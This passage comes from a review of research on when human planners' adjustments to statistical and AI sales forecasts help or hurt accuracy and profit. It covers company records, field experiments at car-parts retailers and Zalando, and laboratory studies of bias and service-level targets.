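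The statistical model sorted the forecasters into two types. For both, larger adjustments went with larger errors, and the link was about twice as strong for one type as for the other. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that large adjustments help most, because the two studies measured different things. De Bruijn and Franses related the size of adjustments to the size of errors, whereas Fildes and colleagues compared the error before and after each adjustment. A product with erratic sales will tend to have large errors whether or not anyone adjusts its forecasts, and forecasters may also make larger adjustments to them.

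The results by direction are a more serious exception. One type of forecaster had larger errors when they raised forecasts than when they cut them by the same amount, as at the British manufacturers. The other type had larger errors when they cut forecasts. When de Bruijn and Franses treated all 67 people as one group, several of these effects seemed to disappear. A company-wide average can therefore hide opposite habits among forecasters, and a rule such as "trust cuts more than increases" may suit only some of them.

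Some of these changes may not have been adjustments at all. In a survey that de Bruijn and Franses cite, only 20 of 42 forecasters said they used the system forecast as an input to their own. The others apparently made a forecast from scratch. Subtracting the system forecast from theirs still produces an "adjustment", but they didn't decide to change the system forecast by that amount. The 20 who started from the system forecast preferred to make small changes.

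### Products that rarely sell

The four-company study left out cases below 10 units, which excluded slow-moving products such as spare parts and specialised medicines. These may sell nothing for several months and then six units at once. A percentage error can't be calculated for a month with no sales. The sensible system forecast may also be one or two units a month, which customers seldom order.

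Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and colleagues (2009) noted in *The effects of integrating management judgement into intermittent demand forecasts* that existing analyses of adjustments had not separated slow-moving products from fast-moving ones. In a 2010 study, Syntetos, Nikolopoulos and Boylan used pharmaceutical industry data to trace the effects of adjustments through to the warehouse. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, the adjustments improved forecast accuracy and had a significant effect on stock levels and service levels (how reliably a company can fill orders from stock).

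This second result matters because the same adjustment can affect accuracy and stock quite differently. If a planner hears that a hospital will order six units next month and raises the forecast from one to six, only one forecast changes, but that change determines whether the order can be filled. If the planner is wrong, the six units may sit on the shelf for half a year. Either outcome would barely change the average error over many months in which nothing sold.

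### About 147,000 forecasts from six studies

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) used the same methods to analyse six publicly available company datasets. They found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the stock-keeping units (SKUs). Cuts, particularly large ones, typically improved forecasts, while increases were more likely than cuts to make them worse.

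This analysis is the broadest evidence available on the direction of adjustments, and it agrees with the four-company study. But it reanalyzes data from earlier studies, so it doesn't count as six further confirmations. It also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of private information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large adjustments succeed because planners have information the system lacks. A statistical correction for bias improved the adjusted forecasts.

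"Just over half" is a count and doesn't measure the amount of error. Suppose planners reduce the error by 30 units on each of five products and increase it by 10 on each of five others. They have helped only half of the products, but total error has fallen by 100 units. The sizes could equally be reversed, which would raise total error by 100 units. To judge whether adjustments are worthwhile, a company needs both the count and the size of the gains and losses. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023), a practitioner article on six datasets, gives a similar count for individual forecasts. Only about half of the adjusted ones were more accurate and less biased than the originals.

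Results varied widely between datasets. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing a 2023 version of the analysis, report that improvements in bias ranged from 37.5% to 77.5% and improvements in forecast value added from 16.5% to 84.4%. These figures are most plausibly the shares of products that improved. If so, planners made forecasts more accurate for about five products in six in the best dataset and only one in six in the worst. The average of just over half is then a poor guide to any particular company, which would learn far more by scoring its own past corrections.

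The same version found that over 56% of the forecasts were adjusted upwards, close to the 54% both in Franses and Legerstee's data and among the manufacturers in the four-company study. So planners make the less reliable kind of adjustment slightly more often. Optimism shows more clearly in how many of the increases were too large or in the wrong direction than in this small surplus. The surplus isn't evidence of optimism by itself, because system forecasts could have been too low more often than too high.

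### Forecasts of the economy

Economists who forecast growth and inflation also adjust the output of their models. They make far fewer forecasts than sales planners and can spend much longer on each. Fildes and colleagues cite three studies, McNees (1990), Turner (1990) and Donihue (1993), as substantial evidence that adjustments for special events can improve these forecasts. McNees also found that forecasters tended to adjust too much. Sales planners' adjustments also contain useful information but tend to be too large.

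Pedersen (2024), in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*, reached a less favourable result. He used predictions of US economic growth that economists submitted to the financial news and data company Bloomberg from 2000 to 2022. The economists predicted growth for the quarter that had just ended, before the government published its first estimate and two later revisions. Pedersen couldn't see their models, so he used their median prediction as the baseline and treated each economist's distance from it as judgement.

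Only 19% of the economists predicted the first estimate more accurately than the median did, and 12% and 24% did so for the two revisions. Pedersen concludes that more than 70% of the economists would have done better to submit the median.

But the median is much harder to beat than a single model, because it combines the predictions of dozens of economists, including their judgement, and many of their individual errors cancel out. An economist could improve on their own model every quarter and still be less accurate than the median. Pedersen's finding is therefore better evidence for combining forecasts than against adjusting them. McNees used unpublished material to evaluate the role of judgement directly, and his comparison is closer to the before-and-after records that companies keep.

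Pedersen found a habit like the one in the pharmaceutical data. Economists who had been above the median for one quarter's first estimate tended to be above it again for the next, with about 10% of the gap carrying over. But his method can't show whether the economists were too optimistic as a group, because it compares them with their own median. If most of them expected too much growth, the median would be too high as well.

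## Why people correct too often and too optimistically

Company records show that planners adjust many forecasts that needed no change and raise forecasts further than sales justify, but the records don't show why. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same planner at the same time. Some explain only why people adjust so often, not why their adjustments are too optimistic.

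### Patterns in random variation

Much of the monthly movement in sales is unpredictable. Forecasting software averages over such movements, but people want to explain them. At the British pharmaceutical subsidiary, Fildes and Goodwin found that managers seemed to believe almost every turn in a sales graph had a predictable cause. A marketing manager who was supposed to be the expert on a product would find it hard to admit not knowing why it sold badly in October.

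People easily find explanations once they look for them. Fildes and Goodwin retell an example in their article on four companies. On the day in December 2003 when news broke of Saddam Hussein's capture, the price of US Treasuries rose, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture.

*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* describes a 1993 experiment by O'Connor, Remus and Griggs, in which MBA and doctoral students forecast artificial series whose level sometimes shifted. The students were slower than simple smoothing methods to detect the real shifts, and they extrapolated from random fluctuations. Because the series were artificial, the students had no market knowledge that could justify this.

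In the four-company records, planners' adjustments improved accuracy most when they followed the latest movement in sales. If chasing noise were the main problem in companies, those adjustments should have done worst. Either the movements were partly real, or the software was slow to respond to them. Noise is also as likely to push sales up as down, so a planner who reacts to every random rise and fall should make cuts that are about as inaccurate as the increases.

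### Adjustments made for colleagues

Some adjustments in the four companies were so small that Fildes and Goodwin compared them to calling cards, left by forecasters to show they were still doing their job. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts that come up early, then accept the rest with little scrutiny because they are tired and feel they have done enough to justify the meeting.

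This is only an anecdote, but a company could test it by shuffling the order of products on the agenda each month. If people adjusted only because of what they knew about a product, its place in the order would make no difference.

The pharmaceutical company shows how such habits can last. Its middle managers chose their forecasting software by nine votes to one, mainly because it seemed easy to use, and the marketing and sales staff particularly liked how easily they could change its forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin identified what each group gained from the arrangement. Logistics managers needed forecasts that looked credible to colleagues who disliked unexplained wiggles, so they refitted the trend until it closely followed the recent data. Product managers could display their knowledge of the market and push a forecast in a direction that suited them. Senior managers received figures that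 appeared to come from advanced software. The vendor could sell a standard product and leave customers to adapt the forecasts by hand.

The managers often justified their changes by pointing out that the software drew straight trend lines, but demand for a medicine rises, levels off and then falls when the patent expires. Yet when one of the researchers suggested a model based on product life cycles, the managers were sceptical. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that the managers used the straight lines partly as a pretext for changes they wanted to make anyway.

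The adjustments made in review meetings lowered the median absolute percentage error from 17.3% to 14.3%, though only 51.3% of them improved the forecast. Measured by the average relative error for each product, downward adjustments reduced errors by 20.1% and upward adjustments increased them by 10.7%. Planners' wish to please an enthusiastic product manager might explain that difference. A wish to look busy can't explain it, because a planner can look just as busy cutting a forecast as raising one.

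The company was running a project to improve its forecasts at the time, but this didn't lead anyone to question the basic process. The process changed only when the parent group moved all its regions to a single software platform, which it chose in 2013. A manager who led the move estimated that it had cut MAPE by about 7 percentage points, but had no data to support this. Staff could still adjust the new system's forecasts.

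### Hope

Fildes and Goodwin think optimism best explains poor upward adjustments. When planners estimate the effect of a promotion, they pick up the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. Fildes and Goodwin compare this to construction projects, which usually take longer and cost more than planned. Optimism is hard to isolate because low estimates can also be deliberate, as when some of those who propose construction projects understate the costs to win the contract.

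People who hope for high sales would also be expected to cut forecasts too little. Fildes and colleagues proposed this hypothesis in 2006 and concluded that the data supported it, but the manufacturers' figures don't fit it well. After planners cut a forecast, it was still too high in 45.8% of cases, slightly less than the 50% expected from unbiased planners. After they raised one, it was too high in 66.4% of cases.

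If hope is the cause, it mainly affects how planners treat good news. This is possible, because planners may hear about promotions from people who want the promotions to succeed, and about lost customers from people with no reason to exaggerate. A cleaner test would give the same information to forecasters who gain from high sales and to forecasters who don't. Ordinary company records can't provide this comparison, because nearly everyone in a company wants its products to sell.

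### Unequal costs and pressure from others

Planners may also forecast more than they expect to sell because running out would cost more than having some left over. Suppose that each unit short costs the company £9 and each unit left over costs £1. Adding one more unit to the stock saves £9 if sales turn out high enough to need it, and wastes £1 if they don't. It is worth adding units until the chance of needing the next one falls to 1 in 10. More generally, the cheapest stock level is the one that will cover demand with probability

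cost of a unit short / (cost of a unit short + cost of a unit left over)

Here that is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. If the two costs are equal, it is 50%, and the best stock level is the same as the median forecast.

People respond to their own incentives as well as the company's. Fildes and Goodwin cite Mello (2009), who describes operations departments that overestimate demand to avoid shortages. Mello also describes underestimates that let sales staff earn rewards for beating the forecast. In a 1994 study of product managers at a multinational, which Fildes and colleagues cite, 92% thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts.

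Surveys differ on the direction of this influence. Sanders and Manrodt (1994) found that 70.4% of their American respondents preferred to forecast too low. In a later survey, cited by Fahimnia and colleagues, 63.9% of forecasters considered a low forecast the costlier mistake, which would push them to forecast too high. Unequal consequences can therefore explain bias in either direction, so a researcher needs to know the consequences of each mistake for the forecaster.

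The clearest field evidence of pressure comes from a chain of car-parts shops, some company-owned and some independently owned. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes the study, by the accounting researchers Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole. The retailer supplies nearly half a million different parts, but an average shop can stock only about 25,000. A model recommends which parts to stock, and a handful of managers can override it.

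In the product category studied, the managers were no more likely to override the model for independent shops than for company-owned ones. But only 7% of overrides for company-owned shops were downward, compared with 37% for independent shops. According to the managers, the independent owners watched their cash more closely and suspected that the model was a sales ploy. The managers tended to give these owners what they wanted, and the stocking decisions got worse, often because a shop went without a part that would probably have sold.

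This comparison is useful because noise-chasing, general optimism and distrust of models should affect both kinds of shop alike. The shops may have differed in other ways, so ownership might not explain the whole gap. Pressure from owners also can't explain why 93% of overrides for company-owned shops were upward.

### Distrust of algorithms, and staying too close to them

People may also adjust a forecast because they don't trust the software. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first study, participants used real application data to predict how well MBA students had done. One group first saw 15 of a statistical model's predictions alongside the true results. Another made 15 predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own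 predictions or the model's would determine their bonus of up to $10.

The model was more accurate than the people in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm Appreciation* that others often cite the Dietvorst paper as evidence of how much people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err.

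Sales planners see their software make errors every month. Some of these errors come from events the software couldn't have known about, such as a tender. Fildes and Goodwin think such errors also made managers trust the software less in months when the misses were pure chance. They cite a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, in which people made larger adjustments to identical forecasts when they thought the source was an algorithm rather than a human expert.

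People may be willing to use a forecast only if they can adjust it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. If a company bans small, mostly harmless adjustments, its planners might ignore the forecasting software altogether.

Explaining the forecast might reduce distrust. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* tested this with people recruited online, who adjusted forecasts of real Walmart sales on one of three screens. One gave no breakdown of the forecast, one showed its parts, such as the trend, the weekly cycle and special events, and one also let people adjust each part separately. Seeing the parts reduced harmful adjustments, but adjusting them separately led to the most harmful adjustments. People were most satisfied with the screen without the breakdown.

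Other research suggests the opposite problem, anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have been given. Fildes and colleagues found that forecasters in the companies they studied tended to give the system forecast too much weight. About 40% of the manufacturers' adjustments were in the right direction but too small. That is weak evidence of anchoring, because sales vary unpredictably and even an unbiased planner would adjust too little about half the time. Neither distrust nor anchoring explains why the manufacturers' increases were so much worse than their cuts.

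### The retailer's other question

The retailer's upward adjustments were the worst in the four-company study. They raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%, and Fildes and Goodwin report that 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues report that 50.6% of the 3,049 increases were in the wrong direction. Among the smaller half of the increases, only 36% were in the right direction. The forecasts that planners chose to raise had a median bias of zero before adjustment and were typically 39% too high afterwards.

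Yet the same planners were good at cutting forecasts. The forecasts they cut were typically 22% too high before the change and about 4% too low after it. Their mistakes when raising forecasts therefore presumably don't come from a poor understanding of demand.

The likely reason is that the planners' raised forecasts were often stock targets, meant to keep shops from running out, and a stock target should be higher than sales most of the time. If weekly sales of a product follow a bell curve with a mean of 500 units and a standard deviation of 40, a forecast of 500 will miss by 32 units on average. A stock of 550 will cover demand in about 89% of weeks, but if it is scored as a forecast, its average error will be 54 units, about 70% higher, even though the planner has judged demand perfectly.

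The raised forecasts turned out higher than sales 83% of the time, which looks much less damning if they are treated as stock levels, because they would have covered demand that often. Fahimnia and colleagues measure service levels by the chance of covering all demand. They say the lowest service level they have seen for fast-moving consumer goods is 85%, and the retailers that supplied their data required 98.5%. As stock levels, the retailer's figures were a little low, unless its shops had other reserves.

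But the planners had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their adjustments left shops with too much stock or too little. They also had to combine two difficult judgments in one adjustment, the effect of a promotion and the size of the safety margin. People usually make better estimates when they can break a task into simpler parts.

A hidden stock target also explains only part of the bias. If the planners had always been setting stock levels, the forecasts they lowered should also have included a margin above expected sales, but sales exceeded those forecasts nearly half the time. Fildes and colleagues say that confusion between forecasts and stock decisions "probably" accounts for much of the bias. How much of the rest came from hopes about promotions is unknown.

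### Forecasters who knew the target but should have ignored it

The retailer's planners had a practical reason to think about stock. Fahimnia, Arvan, Tan and Siemsen (2023) removed that reason in a series of laboratory experiments by telling participants to forecast the most likely demand and paying them for accuracy. The researchers report that participants still took service levels into account, and that the effect came from the service-level information rather than from some other anchor.

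Fahimnia and colleagues then tested whether promotions or a short shelf life changed this effect. They recruited 368 people (the paper's introduction gives 313) in Australia and the Netherlands, mostly experienced forecasters. Each participant saw 30 weeks of sales, with promotional weeks marked, and forecast week 31. Participants did this four times with different data, twice for a normal week and twice for a promotional week. The sales patterns came from either a drink with a nine-month shelf life or bread with a one-day shelf life.

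Some participants saw no service level, some saw 85% and others saw 98.5%. The instructions, both written and spoken, told everyone to forecast only the most likely sales, and explained that other departments would deal with stock later. Participants received $5 for taking part and up to $10 more for accuracy. To reduce the influence of chance, the researchers compared each forecast with the average of past normal weeks, plus the average effect of a promotion where there was one. The mean bias was:

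| Service level shown | Drink, normal week | Drink, promotion | Bread, normal week | Bread, promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −4.6% |
| 85% | −3.9% | −2.9% | +2.0% | −5.4% |
| 98.5% | +3.4% | +7.2% | +5.1% | +5.9% |

Showing forecasters the 98.5% target raised their forecasts by between 3.7 and 10.5 percentage points compared with showing no target, a highly significant effect. The 85% target had no significant effect. Forecasters weren't more cautious about bread, even though any surplus would be wasted the next day. Participants with one to five years in the industry were more biased than those with none, while those with more than five years did about as well as new graduates.

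*Human judgment*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual explanation that a well-known service level draws forecasters' attention far above the middle of the range of likely sales, which is roughly where they should aim. If that were the whole explanation, a target of 85% should also have raised the forecasts, because it too is far above the middle. Fahimnia and colleagues reply that people in the industry regard 85% as low. They also suggest that participants took a high target as a sign of a well-run retailer whose promotions would succeed. In that case, participants were partly drawing a mistaken conclusion about demand, rather than answering a question about stock.

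The effect, at 4 to 10 points, is also too small to account for the retailer's forecasts, which were typically 39% too high. The experiments show that a stock target can influence people who are trying to ignore it, but the retailer's planners were often using one deliberately.

### A remedy for each cause

People may skew forecasts upward because they hold a mistaken belief, have a motive to do so, or are pursuing a goal that nobody has stated. All three look the same in a record of forecast errors. Preference labels may hide the same differences, since a label records which answer someone chose, but not what they thought "better" meant.

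If planners honestly expect too much, a company can train them, show them how similar promotions turned out, or shrink their increases by a fixed proportion. Shrinking works less well when planners have a reason to want a high number. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may distort their figures to pre-empt such a correction. If the system forecast is 500 and the company halves every adjustment, a planner who wants 550 can enter 600.

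When people's corrections are biased by a motive, the remedy is to change who bears the consequences of a mistake. FM magazine suggests supplying the independent car-parts shops on consignment, so that owners pay for a part only once it sells. They would then have less reason to press for low stock.

When the goal is unstated, the company needs two numbers, a sales estimate and a figure that includes a safety margin. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters to estimate the most likely demand first and then adjust for the relative costs of forecasting too high and too low. Asking for both numbers would also help to identify why estimates are too high. If the problem disappears once planners can record their safety margin separately, they were probably answering the wrong question. If it persists, the cause is more likely to be a belief or a motive.

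Even then, forecasters may need to work without seeing the service level, because a high target raised the laboratory participants' forecasts even though they knew that someone else would handle stock. But a company can't simply remove the margin. If the retailer had treated its planners' increases as optimism and cut them back, its forecasts would have become more accurate, but its shops would have run out of stock more often.

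## Field experiments, and corrections to stronger forecasting systems

Scoring an adjustment from company records means comparing how close the final forecast and the software's original forecast came to actual sales. This works only if the choice of forecast doesn't affect sales. It often does, and the company sees only the sales that followed the forecast it used. Suppose a bakery's software forecasts that a shop will sell 80 loaves, the manager raises the forecast to 100, and the shop bakes 100 and sells 95. By this comparison, the adjustment cut the error from 15 loaves to 5. If the manager had left the forecast alone, the shop would have baked and sold 80, and the software's forecast would have looked perfect.

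Prices are harder still, because the purpose of a price cut is to change sales. If a manager discounts a coat and sales double, nobody learns how many coats the shop would have sold at the old price. Economists can try to estimate that number from past prices, but Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos (2024) found in *Observational price variation in scanner data cannot reproduce experimental price elasticities* that the price changes in ordinary supermarket records weren't enough to get it right. Their evidence came from an experiment in which a grocery chain in the American Midwest set 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 stores.

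A company can get around the problem by letting managers override the system for a random selection of products and following the system for the rest. Because the selection is random, any difference in profit larger than chance would produce must come from the overrides. But Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, warn that current experimental designs rely on simplified assumptions about how people make decisions. For example, managers who know that the company will ignore some of their changes may stop making them carefully.

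### Two experiments with car parts

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a retailer of replacement car parts. Its software flagged parts for removal from particular shops, and the merchants, who manage the product range, could keep them. For each part, the company followed the software in a random 15% of the shops and the merchant in the other 85%. The test covered about 4,400 parts and 2,800 shops. Because each part appeared in both groups of shops, differences between parts could not distort the comparison.

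The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, but they raised it for parts in the growth stage of their life cycle and lowered it for mature and declining parts. The evidence for this difference between stages is stronger than the evidence for the average loss, which was significant only at the 10% level in most of the study's robustness checks.

George Mason University's account of this experiment, *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), proposes as a remedy that buyers choose which products to stock and the algorithm distribute the stock among shops. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele later tested a similar division of labour at a spare-parts chain in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (2025). Merchants could change the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still used those forecasts to set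 stock levels. This raised profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation.

The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants. The merchants changed the forecasts for about 80% of established products, by roughly 13% to 17% on average. Kesavan and colleagues derive the condition under which such changes reduce error, which is essentially that R must exceed one half. The merchants' adjustments had a variance of 2,361 and a covariance with the needed change of 2,065. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives an R of about 0.87.

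The adjustments therefore reduced the variance of the forecast error by 2 × 2,065 − 2,361, or about 1,770. Multiplying every adjustment by 0.87 would have reduced it by about 1,810, only slightly more, so these merchants' adjustments were close to the right size, unlike the British manufacturers' increases.

Most of the profit from the adjustments came from a small share of the products. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by the previous year's gross margin, the top tenth accounted for 66% of the total benefit and the top two tenths for 97%. In several of the lower tenths, the adjustments reduced profit. If merchants had reviewed only the top three tenths, the company would have gained about 7% more than it did, with 70% fewer products to review.

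Accuracy was an unreliable guide to profit. The merchants cut the squared error for growth products by more than half but left it almost unchanged for established products as a group. Their adjustments raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small suppliers, although accuracy improved by about the same amount for both. This supports Vermorel's objection that better forecasts don't necessarily earn more money. A company that scored adjustments only on forecast error could therefore misjudge which ones were worth making.

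### Blocking price changes at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the algorithm, but only to lower a price, and they always propose the same discount for every country. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) found that these overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices and 15% of revenue.

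Before an override takes effect, the company's software predicts the profit margin at the manager's price and at the algorithm's price. Huelden and colleagues ranked the overrides by the difference. To limit the commercial risk, their first experiment used only the lower-ranked half, which covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, the company blocked the managers' changes for a random selection of these products without telling the managers. It assigned similar products to the same group so that customers who switched from one coat to a cheaper one wouldn't distort the comparison.

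Blocking the changes raised prices by about 30%. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage increase in profit was so large partly because the products had been earning very little. When Huelden and colleagues split the products into two groups by predicted quality, one group was losing money at the managers' prices.

The second experiment ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time, the company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality. Over the whole range, this had no significant effect on profit. Among the products whose prices managers had tried to change, the results depended on the ranking:

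| Overrides blocked | Effect on revenue | Effect on profit | Standard error for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-ranked half | −21% | +10% | 10 points |
| Higher-ranked half | −51% | −32% | 11 points |
| All | −38% | −13% | 9 points |

The higher-ranked overrides clearly made money, because profit fell by about a third when the company blocked them. The evidence that the lower-ranked ones lost money comes mainly from the first experiment. The second estimate is in the same direction but far smaller than 237%, and it could easily be due to chance. The ranking therefore seems good at identifying overrides worth keeping, but the size of the gain from blocking the others is uncertain.

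Zalando's own software can predict that a manager's price will do well, yet the algorithm didn't choose that price itself. Huelden and colleagues think this is because the algorithm works under safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. Managers can go beyond these limits, and the prediction shows when it is safe to do so. If this is right, some of the managers' contribution came from relaxing a restriction, which doesn't require any information the system lacks.

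Two weeks is also a short time to judge a discount. Category managers often cut prices because they expect to be left with too much stock. Discounting a coat in January may look like a mistake over two weeks but save the company from a deeper discount in March. The experiments may therefore make the managers' price cuts look worse than they were.

### What people could override

The average effects of the overrides differed in sign, and so did the decisions that people were allowed to change:

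| Experiment | What people could change | Average effect of letting them |
|---|---|---|
| Kesavan and Kushwaha | Whether to remove a flagged part from a shop | Profitability fell by 5.77% |
| Kesavan and colleagues | The forecast used by the inventory algorithm | Profitability rose by 4.92% |
| Huelden and colleagues, second experiment | The final price, downwards only and the same in every country | No significant effect on profit |

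Correcting a system's inputs may work better than overriding its decisions. A merchant who expects a part to sell better than forecast can enter the higher figure once, and the algorithm will still work out how much stock is needed. Overriding the final decision also discards the algorithm's other calculations. At Zalando, the algorithm set different discounts for the same product in different countries, and managers removed much of that variation by applying uniform discounts. People may also interfere with the timing of a decision. In another field experiment, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept putting off orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't.

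But the results within each experiment don't fit this explanation well. The car-parts merchants overrode final decisions and still raised profits on growth products. Zalando's managers also overrode final decisions, and their better overrides raised profits. At the spare-parts chain, merchants who changed only the inputs reduced profits on some low-earning products.

The choice of products could explain much of the difference. The first car-parts experiment covered only parts that the software had flagged for removal, so most were presumably poor sellers. At the spare-parts chain, nearly all the benefit came from the highest-earning products. An experiment there on only the lower-earning products might well have found a loss. The first group of merchants could also make mistakes in only one direction, by keeping a part that should have gone, whereas the second group could raise or lower a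 forecast.

To separate the two explanations, a company would need to randomize, within one set of products, whether merchants could change the forecast or the final decision. Until someone does this, the evidence is stronger that it matters which products people correct than that it matters at what stage they correct them.

### Adjustments to machine-learning forecasts

The older company records mostly involve simple statistical software, and a better system leaves smaller errors to correct. If a forecast is 100 units too low, a planner who adds 50 halves the error. If a new system's forecast is only 20 units too low, adding 50 overshoots and raises the error from 20 to 30. Planners who keep their old habits can therefore start making forecasts worse even though their judgement hasn't declined. By analogy, people who learned to edit the drafts of a weak language model might over-edit those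 of a stronger one, but forecasting data can't show whether they do.

*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million forecasts that a machine-learning system made for a large European retailer in 2019. Each forecast was for one product in one store on one day. According to KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, planners adjusted about 5% of them, or around 1.5 million, and only half of the adjustments improved the forecast.

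The planners didn't improve accuracy on average. They made large increases more often than large cuts, but the increases were often wrong and the cuts were generally more accurate, as in the records from older software. Price, freshness and discounts most influenced which products they adjusted. Planners also tended to overcompensate for weather or discounts that the system had already taken into account. If the system has added 40 units for a hot weekend and the planner adds another 40 for the same reason, the forecast counts the weekend twice. This mistake becomes easier to make as a system uses more data, unless planners can see what it has included.

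A success rate of one half is about the same as the rate in the review meetings at the British pharmaceutical subsidiary, which used much simpler software. But the two companies sold different products and forecast over different periods, so the comparison can't show whether better software has made planners' corrections less useful.

As a further check, companies sometimes have a supervisor choose between the system's forecast and the planner's revision. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, they told supervisors how likely adjustments were to improve the forecast overall, but the supervisors' choices were still too optimistic. A second person may therefore share the planner's bias, so human review is a doubtful substitute for a statistical filter such as Zalando's ranking.

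### Falling errors and falling sales at a bakery

Fahse and Schmitt (2023), in *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids*, followed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions over 69 months at a bakery company that introduced an AI forecasting system during that period. The staff soon came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. Overall, the staff increased the error when they overrode the system.

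If accuracy were all that mattered, the bakery should have discouraged overrides. But the system was designed to reduce forecast error and with it overproduction, so its forecasts drifted downwards, and sales fell with them. When a shop bakes too little and sells out, its low sales also become part of the data the system uses for its next forecast.

Some of the overrides that counted as errors may have protected sales, but Fahse and Schmitt's results don't show how many. To find out, the bakery would have to randomly vary how much its shops baked, or record how many customers left without what they wanted.

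In *Modern Centaurs* (Beese and Fahse, 2023), an online study based on Walmart's sales data, forecasts couldn't affect sales in this way, but participants' changes still consistently made the AI forecasts less accurate. Participants at first underestimated the system's accuracy and overestimated how much they could improve on it. Their opinion of the system rose quickly, they changed their behaviour, and the combined forecasts got better. Since they presumably had no inside knowledge of Walmart's plans, the study mainly shows that adjusting a good forecast without new information makes it less accurate.

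### How much intervention, and for which products

Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, varied how much people could intervene in a machine-learning forecast. They worked with a multinational consumer-goods supplier to one of China's largest online retailers. Fifteen forecasters, each with more than four years' experience in online retail, supervised the supplier's six-step forecasting process.

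The researchers randomly assigned 1,888 products to three conditions. For 873 products, the system worked alone. For another 746, forecasters could intervene at the two main steps, where they could change the estimated regional pattern of demand and the balance between the supplier's forecast and the retailer's. For the remaining 269, they could intervene at all six. After adjusting for differences between the products, Revilla and colleagues estimated these average errors:

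| Product and forecast | System alone | Two steps | All six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

(The two forecast periods use different error measures, so the figures are comparable only within a row.)

For products launched within the previous six months, full intervention more than doubled the error. For established products, it halved the error of the 13-week forecasts, but the best two-week forecasts came from the group in which people could intervene at only two steps. Giving the same experienced forecasters more opportunities to correct the system did not reliably help.

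The large number of products makes these estimates look more solid than they are. Revilla and colleagues used only the results from the last of the 50 weeks, in April 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted ordinary shopping in China. They also limited the number of products in the six-step group to keep the forecasters' workload manageable. If new products were spread evenly across the groups, only about 70 of them received full intervention.

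The result for new products also conflicts with the car-parts experiments, in which merchants were most useful for products in their growth stage. One possible reason is that a spare part can stay in that stage for years. Merchants may know how many cars of a recent model are on the road and roughly when they will start to need repairs, whereas forecasters have little comparable knowledge about a shampoo launched last month. So a company can't tell from a short sales history alone whether to let people correct a forecast.

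### Switching to an AI system

A company that replaces its forecasting software is the best place to look for a change in planners' habits. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, studied about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer as it moved from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. They also ran two laboratory experiments in which they could vary the system's label and performance separately.

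People made smaller adjustments as the system's performance improved, as they should, since better forecasts need less correction. They also tended to lower forecasts that were too high and raise those that were too low. But they reacted more strongly to poor performance when the forecasts came from an AI system, both in the laboratory and at the retailer. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to higher expectations of AI systems, which make their mistakes more disappointing.

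At the retailer, users also made larger adjustments to the AI forecasts in general. McKinley and colleagues found no such effect in the laboratory after separating the type of system from its performance. The laboratory result is better evidence about the effect of the AI label itself, because a company that changes its software may also change its staff training, screens and routines at the same time.

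McKinley and colleagues measured how much people changed the forecasts, so their results don't show whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate. Planners could make smaller adjustments and still overshoot if the system's errors shrank even faster. If the typical needed change falls from 100 units to 20 and the typical adjustment falls from 50 to 45, planners have responded to the better system, but not by enough.

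### Language models that revise forecasts

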